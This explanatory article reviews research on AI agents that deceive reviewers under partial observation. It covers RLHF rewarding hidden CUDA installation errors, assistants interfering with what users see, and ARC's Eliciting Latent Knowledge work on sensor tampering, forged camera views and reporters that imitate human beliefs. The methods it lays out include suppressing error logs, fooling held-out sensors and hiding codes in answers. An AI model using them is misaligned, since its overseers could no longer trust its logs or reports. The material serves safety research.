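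But overrating alone doesn't show that a policy is bad. Suppose two actions look alike on camera. One is excellent when it works but usually goes wrong, and the other is good and reliable. The reliable action is the right choice, but the reviewer overrates it because they think it might be the excellent one. An action can also be better than it looks and still be a poor choice, if the reviewer confuses the best action with a disaster.

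### A software installation with numbers

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while a reviewer reads the log. The agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. It has three options once the drivers are in place:

- stop there
- install CUDA with normal logging, which records success or failure
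- install CUDA with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log

Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$. Let $p$ be the probability that the CUDA installation succeeds. If the log shows only the driver installation, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. Let $h$ be the probability the reviewer gives to a hidden failure.

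When $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, a visible failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4 points. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the reviewer sees a log that is equally likely to mean the agent stopped, so the apparent return is −2, halfway between −5 and 1. A hidden failure therefore looks two points better than a visible one, although it is actually one point worse. The upper half of the table gives the averages for this case.

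| Chance of success and reviewer's suspicion | Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.5$ | Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| | Install, normal log | **3.5** | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Install, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | 1.5 | 0 |
| $p = 0.1$, $h = 0.9$ | Stop | **1** | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| | Install, normal log | −2.5 | **−2.5** | 0 | 0 |
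| | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

RLHF selects the option that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation, even though normal logging is better. The loss is only half a point because the assumed penalty for hiding a failure is small.

When installing is worthwhile, hiding errors beats honest logging as long as $h < 5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, honest logging is better only if the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a bare log conceals a failure. If the reviewer minds hidden failures much more, say $r = 45$, anything more than 10% is enough, because the reviewer then marks bare logs down heavily for the failures they might conceal.

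Making the reviewer more suspicious can also reward the wrong decision, as the lower half of the table shows. The installation now succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A reviewer who is 90% sure that a bare log conceals a failure scores this correct decision at −4.4. The agent scores higher through overjustification, which here means attempting the installation with full logging so that even a visible failure shows it hid nothing.

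When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the agent should stop, but ordinary RLHF does not train it to do so, however trusting or suspicious the reviewer is. If the agent installs with errors hidden, a failure leaves the same bare log as stopping and a success is visible, so installing this way always looks better to the reviewer than stopping.

A companion example has the opposite logging problem. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose installer normally logs only errors. Silence may therefore mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can ask for a long, detailed log, but the reviewer would rather not read it. Suppose the installation works half the time and the long log lowers the reward by one point. If the reviewer thinks there is more than a 30% chance that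 silence means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip NumPy and still get credit. If the reviewer thinks the chance is less than 30%, RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log. In both cases, the best policy is to install NumPy with the default log.

The researchers checked these predictions in simulation. They calculated how a synthetic reviewer who followed the model would choose between 28 pairs of runs, fitted rewards to those choices and computed the best policy for those rewards. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings they tabulated, including the two above. When they varied the reviewer's beliefs and the penalties, the behaviour switched at the predicted threshold in every case in the CUDA example and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real people, because the synthetic reviewer was built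 to follow the formula.

### What ratings can't reveal

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it ignores the reviewer's partial view. If developers knew exactly what the reviewer believes on seeing each recording, they could fit rewards that explain the ratings in light of those beliefs. The researchers tried this in the same four settings, and it found the best policy in three. In the other, the CUDA case with $p = 0.5$ and $h = 0.5$, the agent still hid its errors.

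This is because different values can lead to exactly the same ratings. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose a reviewer who sees a success thinks it equally likely that errors were or weren't suppressed, and both kinds of success are really worth 10 points. The reviewer would make the same choices, with the same probabilities, if a success with suppressed errors were worth 110 points and an ordinary success −90, because the average is still 10. A learner that settled on the second set of values would train the agent to suppress errors, and more ratings wouldn't correct it.

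*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the set of such undetectable changes the *ambiguity* and characterises it exactly. Let $\mathbf B$ be the operation that turns a return function into the reviewer's expected return for each recording, and let $\Gamma$ be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences. Apart from an added constant, the return functions that fit the ratings differ from the true one by the members of

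$$\ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The kernel, $\ker \mathbf B$, contains every change to the returns whose average, under the reviewer's beliefs, is zero for every recording. The image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every change that some set of rewards for states could produce. If only the zero change belongs to both, the ratings determine the return function, up to the constant.

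That happens in the NumPy example. The reviewer is unsure only whether silence after the Python installation means a quiet success or no attempt. Runs that the reviewer can identify for certain determine the values of installing Python and of stopping, and therefore the value of stopping after Python. The reviewer's rating of silence is a known mixture of that value and the value of a quiet success, so the value of a quiet success can be calculated. Timing can also help. In another example, two hidden events look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the ratings of short and long gaps are enough to separate their values.

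When two outcomes look identical and nothing else distinguishes them, a return function can fit all the ratings and still rank a terrible outcome above everything else. Training that accounts for the reviewer's beliefs can do worse than ordinary RLHF if it happens to pick a bad return function from those that fit. The theory also left some ambiguity in the CUDA case with $p = 0.1$, and the researchers attributed the good result there to luck.

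The paper gives an example in which no pattern of ratings gets around this, even if the reviewer gives ratings that don't reflect their honest expectations. In the vault version, the agent can leave the pedestal empty, put a glass copy on it, or guard the real diamond by a method that occasionally fails and leaves the pedestal empty. Guarding the diamond is best, but the copy and the diamond look the same, so they get the same rating. If that rating is higher than the one for an empty pedestal, the agent uses the copy, because it always looks right. If it is lower, the agent leaves the pedestal empty. If the two ratings are equal, all three options tie.

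### The assumptions behind these results

Real people aren't Boltzmann-rational, and they don't calculate expected returns over every possible sequence of states. The researchers consider Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption and expect problems to be at least as bad in practice. It is also unrealistic to know the reviewer's beliefs exactly, but they prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

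The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state, not directly on the agent's actions. This leaves out an agent that reports on its own work, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. The model can still represent some tampering if the modeller counts it as part of the state. The CUDA example does this by treating a logged failure and a hidden failure as different states, and a modeller could treat a photograph taped over a lens the same way.

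Most importantly, the reviewer's beliefs stay fixed while training searches for a policy that exploits them. If the reviewer knew the policy, understood the environment perfectly and reasoned as an ideal Bayesian, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$ for every policy. They would still misjudge individual recordings, but their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. They wouldn't need to see the recordings, because they could calculate the average return from the policy itself.

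In the search over 10,000 invented plans, a reviewer who knew that the planner always prefers a forgery would treat a perfect-looking winner as a forgery and would almost always be right. No actual reviewer knows this much about a large neural network, and the paper calls the case unrealistic. The case still shows that a partial view fools people on average only when they also have wrong expectations about what the agent does.

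### Modelling what the reviewer thinks they saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace probabilities over whole state sequences with something closer to how people think. In their model, a reviewer judges a run by its *features*, such as whether the robot has grasped the ball. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in run $\xi$, let $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ be how strongly the reviewer believes it to be present after seeing observation $o$, and let $R_\omega$ be how much they like it. The true return and the reviewer's score are then

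$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega.$$

The proposal is to treat the score as a rating of what the reviewer believed had happened. For example, if developers know that OpenAI's reviewers wrongly believed the robot was grasping the object, they can conclude from the good ratings that people want the robot to grasp the object, and train it to do that.

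A toy example shows how the inference works. A child called Alice rates four stories, and the developers know which features she sees in each:

| Story | Features Alice sees | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rule-breaking + moral lesson | −3 |
| 2 | non-linear plot + moral lesson | 1 |
| 3 | scariness + moral lesson | 0 |
| 4 | 3 × non-linear plot + 2 × moral lesson | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that a non-linear plot is worth 2 and a moral lesson is worth −1. The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict what Alice would think of any story, if the developers can measure these features in it.

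The method can work even when the reviewer misreads what they see, within limits. In another example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because they believe none of the code has a vulnerability, their scores carry no information about how they feel about vulnerabilities, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores perfectly. If the reviewer also rates a fifth piece of code and notices a vulnerability in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still miss the other one. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the feature lists the reviewer believed they saw.

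For the vault, this suggests showing the reviewer some recordings in which a fake diamond is obvious. Their low scores would establish that they dislike fakes, and the developers could then penalise a perfect fake that the reviewer had approved. But the developers would have to know that it was a fake. The method requires $\lambda$, the true features of each run, which nobody can see in the hard cases. It also requires an account of which features the reviewer cares about and what they believed each time.

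Nobody could write down a person's full set of features, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute model. The substitute *covers* the true model if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model can. If a covering model is also complete, developers can recover the true return function without knowing the reviewer's features. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

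Prior knowledge can remove some of that ambiguity. In one example, a reviewer watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, but sees the grid only from below and so can't tell which row anything is in. The ambiguity remains if the model allows mirror-image positions to have different rewards, but disappears if the developers assume that the reviewer values those positions equally. The ratings alone could not have resolved it, so the answer depends on that assumption being right.

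To put this into practice, they suggest adapting foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, to supply both the features of a run and an estimate of the reviewer's beliefs. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They present the idea as a preliminary proposal for others to test. It would help with a convincing fake only if the model's features distinguished glass from diamond when the video did not, so it relies on latent knowledge. It also needs a good model of human error, because developers who wrongly conclude that the reviewer was fooled will change a rating that was right.

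### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

All these failures come from training on approval. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) remove that cause and ask whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps would ever reduce what that person can see.

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what they value, so the assistant has to learn it. The game is partially observable if each player may see only part of the world. An *optimal pair* is a policy for the person and a policy for the assistant that together achieve the highest possible expected reward.

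An assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy, because a person can blur the sharp one but can't fully restore the blurred one. An assistant that sends the blurred copy when it could just as easily send the sharp one is interfering. A robber who swaps the diamond is not interfering in this sense, because the swap changes the world.

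Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this interference "deception" because a person who knows the game and the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. The interference makes that person less certain about the world, but not systematically wrong about it.

The results depend on what the person and the assistant each know. Suppose the assistant has *no private information*, meaning that the person's observations always determine what the assistant has observed. Then there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the person can take their observations at face value. This is because a person who sees more detail could always ignore it and act as before, so the extra detail never has to make the outcome worse.

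In this example, the assistant reveals the kind of failure that an assistant trained on approval had a reason to hide. It installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 points on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair gains 0.5 points on average.

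An assistant can have good reason to hide information when it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. It should remove the incompatible ones, so the user can pick any remaining version and be sure it works. Emmons and colleagues use this game to prove that sometimes *every* optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere with what the person sees, even though the person is acting optimally and takes the list at face value.

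If the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the person, every game has an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions. But messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the researchers still expect interference to matter in practice.

Removing entries to help the user seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that a person deciding alone is never worse off with more information. Judging the assistant's whole policy instead of its single actions resolves this. A user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions can learn something from the shortened list that the full list doesn't show. By this standard, every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere.

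The optimal pair of strategies may require the user to behave oddly. Suppose a user must choose between two computers that both have ordinary processors and differ only in brand. The assistant will later choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors on the user's behalf, and it doesn't know which they prefer. The first choice is worth at most 1 point, and the second is worth 10. In principle, the user could signal the more important preference through an agreed code, such as picking the computer on the left if they like graphics processors. If the user instead picks the better of the two computers, their choice reveals nothing about that preference. The assistant then does best by making one of the two look like it has graphics processors and watching which one the user picks.

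This is interference even at the level of the whole policy, and a benevolent assistant has shown the person something false. The result holds even if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send messages to the person. It depends on the person acting *naively*, which means choosing whatever gives the highest immediate reward whenever their choice doesn't affect the state of the world. If both can communicate freely, there is again an optimal pair of policies without interference, because the person can state their preference.

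Human error gives the assistant another incentive to withhold information. Suppose that one of two options for a command is better than the other, by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page shows which option is better and by how much, and a short summary shows only which is better. A perfectly rational user would do equally well with either. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$ who reads the manual picks the wrong option 27% of the time when the difference is 1 point, and almost never when it is 7, for an average gain of 3.86 points over the worse option. With the summary, the user always sees an expected difference of 4 points, errs about 2% of the time and gains an average of 3.93, so the assistant should show the summary.

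Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive $\beta$ there is a game of this kind in which neither side has private information and the assistant must interfere to do its best for the person. The gain from interfering is small and depends on the Boltzmann formula, under which people choose less well when they learn that little is at stake. Whether real users behave this way is an empirical question.

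A simulated shopping game combines these incentives. Each of five products has two qualities, and its value is their sum. The person sees only one quality of each product, while the assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide any product from the person. When the assistant had no private information, every additional product it hid lowered the average payoff over 30,000 simulated games. When it knew more, hiding more products raised the payoff, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wasted what the person knew about it. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, effectively making the choice for the person.

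An owner who discovers that the vault's agent has switched off a camera can't conclude from that alone that the agent is working against them. The agent may have been sparing them a confusing picture or steering them away from an option it knew to be bad. Similarly, an agent that maximises apparent return and one that shares the owner's goals could both suppress the same error message. The reassuring result about assistants without private information doesn't apply to the vault, because the agent's predictor may represent a lot that the owner never sees.

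Other facts can help tell the two apart. If the agent could easily have explained itself in words the owner understands, it had less need to hide anything. It also matters whether the owner ended up better off, although in the hard cases the owner can't check. The existence of innocent explanations doesn't show how common they are. These theorems assume that the assistant shares the person's goals perfectly, which is what an owner who finds a dark camera would want to establish.

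Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it. This would work well with an assistant that shares the user's goals, but an agent trained on approval would have a reason to leave out any disclosure that lowered its score, unless the reviewer could notice the omission.

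## Proposed safeguards and the arguments against them

The simplest way to help reviewers notice what a video leaves out is to show them more. The vault's owner can install more cameras, point some at each other so that they are hard to tamper with all at once, and pay the reviewers to watch closely. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because nobody can say in advance how capable a planner must be before the extra sensors stop helping. They also think it is a bad sign if the owner has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI system, since the search for ways to fool people continues after each purchase.

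### Sensors the planner has no reason to fool

John Maxwell, who answered the SmartVault report with several proposals, suggested keeping some sensors, such as a few microphones and a seismograph, out of the planner's score. A forged scene that fools the cameras then scores the same whether or not it also fools the microphones. If fooling the microphones takes effort that could have made the picture more convincing, the planner won't try to fool them, and a mismatch between their readings and the cameras' will expose the forgery. The owner can check for a mismatch before anyone carries out the plan if the predictor also forecasts the held-out readings and the score ignores those forecasts.

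Some forgeries fool the held-out sensors by accident. A glass copy on the pedestal looks right to every camera, including those that don't count towards the score. Adding ordinary cameras can make such forgeries more likely. Taping a photograph over the lens may be the easiest way to fool one camera, but a single glass copy may be less work than twenty photographs. A held-out sensor should therefore measure a different kind of property, such as weight. Held-out sensors also offer less protection against a thief, who has reasons of their own to fool every sensor.

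Each time the check catches a forger, a later pass becomes weaker evidence that a system is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers think their training method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method produces an honest system 90% of the time, a forger that the held-out sensors catch 9% of the time, and a forger that fools every sensor 1% of the time. For a bad method, the figures are 10%, 80% and 10%. If the first system they build passes, there is a 10% chance that it fools every sensor. If they catch three forgers in a row and the fourth system passes, the chance is about 50%, because the three failures show that the method is almost certainly bad. The risk is greater if the developers keep adjusting one design until it passes, because they are then searching for systems that pass.

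Maxwell's held-out readings could also help people label examples for training an AI system to answer questions about the vault. Christiano doubts that this would make the answers honest. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, he describes a system that learns to predict every sensor's readings, including the held-out ones, and gives the answer a person would reach from the full set. It might detect the held-out sensors or infer their likely locations from the owner's past habits. It doesn't have to be right about all of them, because it can include any sensor that might exist.

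A related proposal is to predict readings from sensors that nobody has built. The owner repeatedly installs a sensor at a random place and angle, and trains a model to predict the sensor's readings from its description. Reviewers can then request the predicted view from anywhere, including places with no physical camera for a thief to cover.

But every sensor in the training data existed. If the predictor has good evidence that nobody installed the sensor in question, it may predict what the data file would contain if someone entered that sensor's description anyway, which might not be a view of the vault. Christiano expects this problem to be worse for sensors that people obviously couldn't build. Even if the predictor predicts as if the sensor had been installed, its answer may be useless. If the AI system searches for sensors and tampers with those it finds, it would have tampered with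 this one too, so the correct prediction is a doctored reading.

In the extreme case, no sensor would help. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that takes apart the objects in the room and replaces them with copies that pass almost any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. This scenario is a problem only if reviewers can look at the actions that build the army and see nothing suspicious.

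### Investigating afterwards

An owner who suspects something is wrong could run new experiments. For example, a second AI system might talk them through building an X-ray machine that shows the pedestal is empty. This fails if the vault's system also controls the instruments that record the result. One might reply that the vault's system can't corrupt every instrument, because it needs accurate readings from some of them in order to act. Christiano answers that it could build new instruments for itself elsewhere, or hide the true readings in the fine detail of an innocent-looking video.

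An experiment can also produce evidence of tampering in a vault nobody has touched. The owner might allow for this by counting steps, assuming that real tampering is quicker to expose than fake tampering is to stage. Christiano gives an example where this fails. Suppose tampering that took $10N + 100$ steps to carry out takes $N$ steps to expose. Simple tampering that took 200 steps then takes 10 to expose. But tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to expose, which is longer than staging the simple kind in an honest vault, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks the safest.

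Another approach is to check whether a plan closely resembles visible tampering. Whoever fakes a camera's picture has to specify what the picture will show. If a reviewer changes that part of the plan slightly and the predicted picture shows something physically impossible, they know that the original plan was tampering too, even if they don't understand how it worked. But some plans may be too brittle to vary. In Christiano's extreme example, the AI system's first action is to install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any altered version of the plan then does nothing, so reviewers have no visible tampering to compare with the original. A less contrived plan could be brittle because it has to prepare early for chaotic events. Brittle forgeries would therefore remain among the plans that pass this test, even if reviewers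 reject every plan that fails it.

### Questioning the predictor

These safeguards all use the predictor only as a source of recordings. Christiano and colleagues would instead question it about its latent knowledge, including any tampering its forecast already accounts for. If a reviewer could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering would work.

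The developers picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning the result into a video. They add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the first stage to answer questions in words. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does, including some obvious attempts at tampering. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI produces forgeries that nobody can detect.

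To find out whether it would, Christiano and colleagues work through a simple case in which the predictor is a *Bayes net*. This is a network of variables, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" or "What is the voltage on this wire?", with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends on the first. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, calculates probabilities for the others, and uses these to predict the second part of the video. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

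A *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of those descriptions fits. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

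| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect copy between frames | Diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

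Developers can train the reporter only on cases like those in the top three rows, because people would label the last one wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers on the top three rows, so training may produce either. If people sometimes mislabel cases, training favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes. A planner that relies on the simulator's answers is again searching for whatever would fool a person.

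Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. But they argue that some of a real predictor's reasoning will probably resemble inference in a Bayes net, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy network and fail on a tidy one. This is a fair defence of the test case as a minimum standard, but it leaves open which reporter ordinary training would find, and they say they don't know.

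### Looking for better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method produces the wrong reporter, and the builder tries again.

The builder starts by having a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

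The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an unusually thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches every label the operator can produce, except on tricks that also fool the predictor, and the translator gets those wrong too. But a more capable planner might use an attack that no person could think of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through an undiscovered property of transistors, and this reporter would miss it.

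The builder tries to improve people's understanding by using AI assistants to speed up science. Researchers have proposed ways to train such assistants safely, for instance by breaking tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work perfectly. The operator could then use the new science to devise tricks that the thorough imitator would miss.

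The breaker answers that explaining the predictor's knowledge to people may take more computation than acquiring it did. Ordinary training produced that knowledge by adjusting numbers until the predictor's forecasts improved. A network that predicts how proteins fold may need much less computation than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a safeguard that needs only slightly more computation than the unsafe system, since otherwise developers may not use it. Within that limit, the assistants might teach people less than the predictor has learned, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed people that the limit allows.

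The builder next proposes that people skip the science and adopt the best predictive model directly. A speculative method called *imitative generalization* would search through possible changes to people's beliefs and pick the one that lets them make the best predictions. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". It might predict pixels very well from quantities that mean nothing to the people using it, who could then label only the pixels. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*. They worry less about the usual example, in which a person thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI models atoms, than about messier mismatches that nobody could describe as a change of scale.

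Christiano and colleagues offer a hopeful reply, comparing the situation to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our world. Discovering its rules might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code and could see its results might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right match for any model they were given, but they don't have one.

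### Penalising the wrong reporter

If both reporters, the human simulator and the translator, fit all the labels, developers could try to choose between them by penalising complexity. This might favour the translator, which only has to locate each concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's complexity grows with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on human reasoning, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

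Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computing time more promising, because a translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation. They couldn't rule out that someone might design questions hard enough to prevent this.

Another proposed safeguard is to penalize the reporter for every part of the predictor's calculation that it waits for. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor works out whether the rip appears on video. This safeguard can fail if the thief makes sure the camera is showing a false picture before deciding whether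 to steal anything. At that point it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen, so a reporter penalized for waiting would say that it is safe.

Checking whether answers are consistent with each other can also help detect a human simulator. Suppose people believe that a random plan has a 1% chance of protecting the diamond and, independently, a 1% chance of faking the picture, and that otherwise the diamond visibly disappears. When the diamond looks safe, they think protection and fakery are about equally likely. If the predictor gives a plan a 50% chance of leaving the diamond looking safe, a human simulator will report about a 25% chance of protection, a 25% chance of fakery and almost no chance of both. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. Across many such plans, this shortage of cases with both would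 reveal the simulator.

The real events might also exclude each other, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of them. A cheating reporter could also learn to add correlations that cancel the ones that would expose it, and might then look more consistent than an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

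### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of winners, so none of them solved the problem. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

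The group of proposals with the most winners rewards the reporter for helping another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers ought to help because they describe the world compactly. However, a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Several entrants blocked this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide a code in its answers about details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can avoid asking irrelevant questions like that one. But when tampering is a real possibility, the observations don't settle whether it happened either, so a reporter could use its answer to that question as part of its code.

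Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The world is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so a translator's answers barely change, but a simulator's switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents.

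Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant who signed as "P", suggested compressing the predictor's internal state until it no longer revealed what the video would show but could still be used to answer questions. ARC's counterexample is that the most efficient way to compress it may be to calculate what a person would believe and store only that. ARC isn't sure that any computer could do this in practice, and it expects the best method to work like a translator in some places and a simulator in others.

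Other winners would train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, expecting an honest reporter to need only a small update each time. This resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC objects that a predictor may add an entirely new way of representing the world. An honest reporter would then need a large update, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part.

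ARC described some of these counterexamples as needing extra pessimistic assumptions about the world, so the prize made the known failures more specific. A developer who combined several of the winning methods would fail only if multiple unlucky conditions were all true at once, though nobody knows how likely that is.

### Does the diamond appear for the usual reason?

A reporter has to put the predictor's knowledge into human terms. By late 2022 ARC was concentrating on a way to avoid that step, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on screen because it is really there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that picture. Then, for each new plan predicted to show a diamond, they check whether the same explanation holds.

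A camera's picture of a diamond normally stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between frames, the picture stays the same because the robber studied the original and built a lookalike. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a copy accurate to the last atom would count as an anomaly, because the usual explanation for the unchanged picture is that nothing large disturbed the atoms.

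The training cases may include a little undetected tampering, so the best explanation of them may include tampering as one of many reasons. Let reason $k$ account for a share $p_k$ of the cases in which the diamond appears, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the share due to bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ could be the complete list of good ones if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k.$$

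The method flags a new case if any set of reasons that covers at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the training cases fails to explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5% and that the diamond appears because no thief came in 95% of the training cases, because the vault stopped a thief in 4.9%, and because of tampering in 0.1%. The first two reasons cover 99.9% of cases without the third, so the method flags tampering. Any set that leaves out successful defences covers at most 95.1%, which is below the required 99.5%, so the method accepts successful defences.

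If thieves were rarer in training, so that successful defences also accounted for only 0.1%, the method would flag them too. This is a serious weakness because the owner wants a capable planner mainly for its clever new defences, and the method would flag those as readily as tampering.

ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, to distinguish a new defence from tampering. Both sensors respond to the diamond on its pedestal, whether the night is quiet or a new defence is in use. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. The method could therefore accept new reasons for the diamond's safety as long as the two readings still agree for the usual reason. It is less clear how the method would treat a glass copy of exactly the right weight, since both sensors would again be responding to a single object.

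All of this depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have, and on a way to find explanations for large networks, which ARC thought might be impossible. The idea still has an advantage over a reporter, because developers need only a set of cases that are almost all honest and don't have to label forgeries they can't detect.

### If the predictor doesn't output pictures

The SmartVault's predictor generates video, but future predictors may not. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argues that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves. He favours the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, in which a network predicts an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the contents of later frames. Such a prediction might be closer to a belief than a photograph, and it could in principle include the fact that someone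 has hacked the camera.

But people can't read an embedding, so something has to translate it, and the developers would have to train the translator without rewarding it for saying what people want to hear. That again leaves a choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. Another problem is that training in LeCun's design compares the prediction with an embedding of the frames the camera recorded. If a perfect forgery produces the same frames as an honest scene, it also produces the same embedding. Any knowledge of the forgery is then in the calculations that led to the prediction, as in a predictor that generates video.

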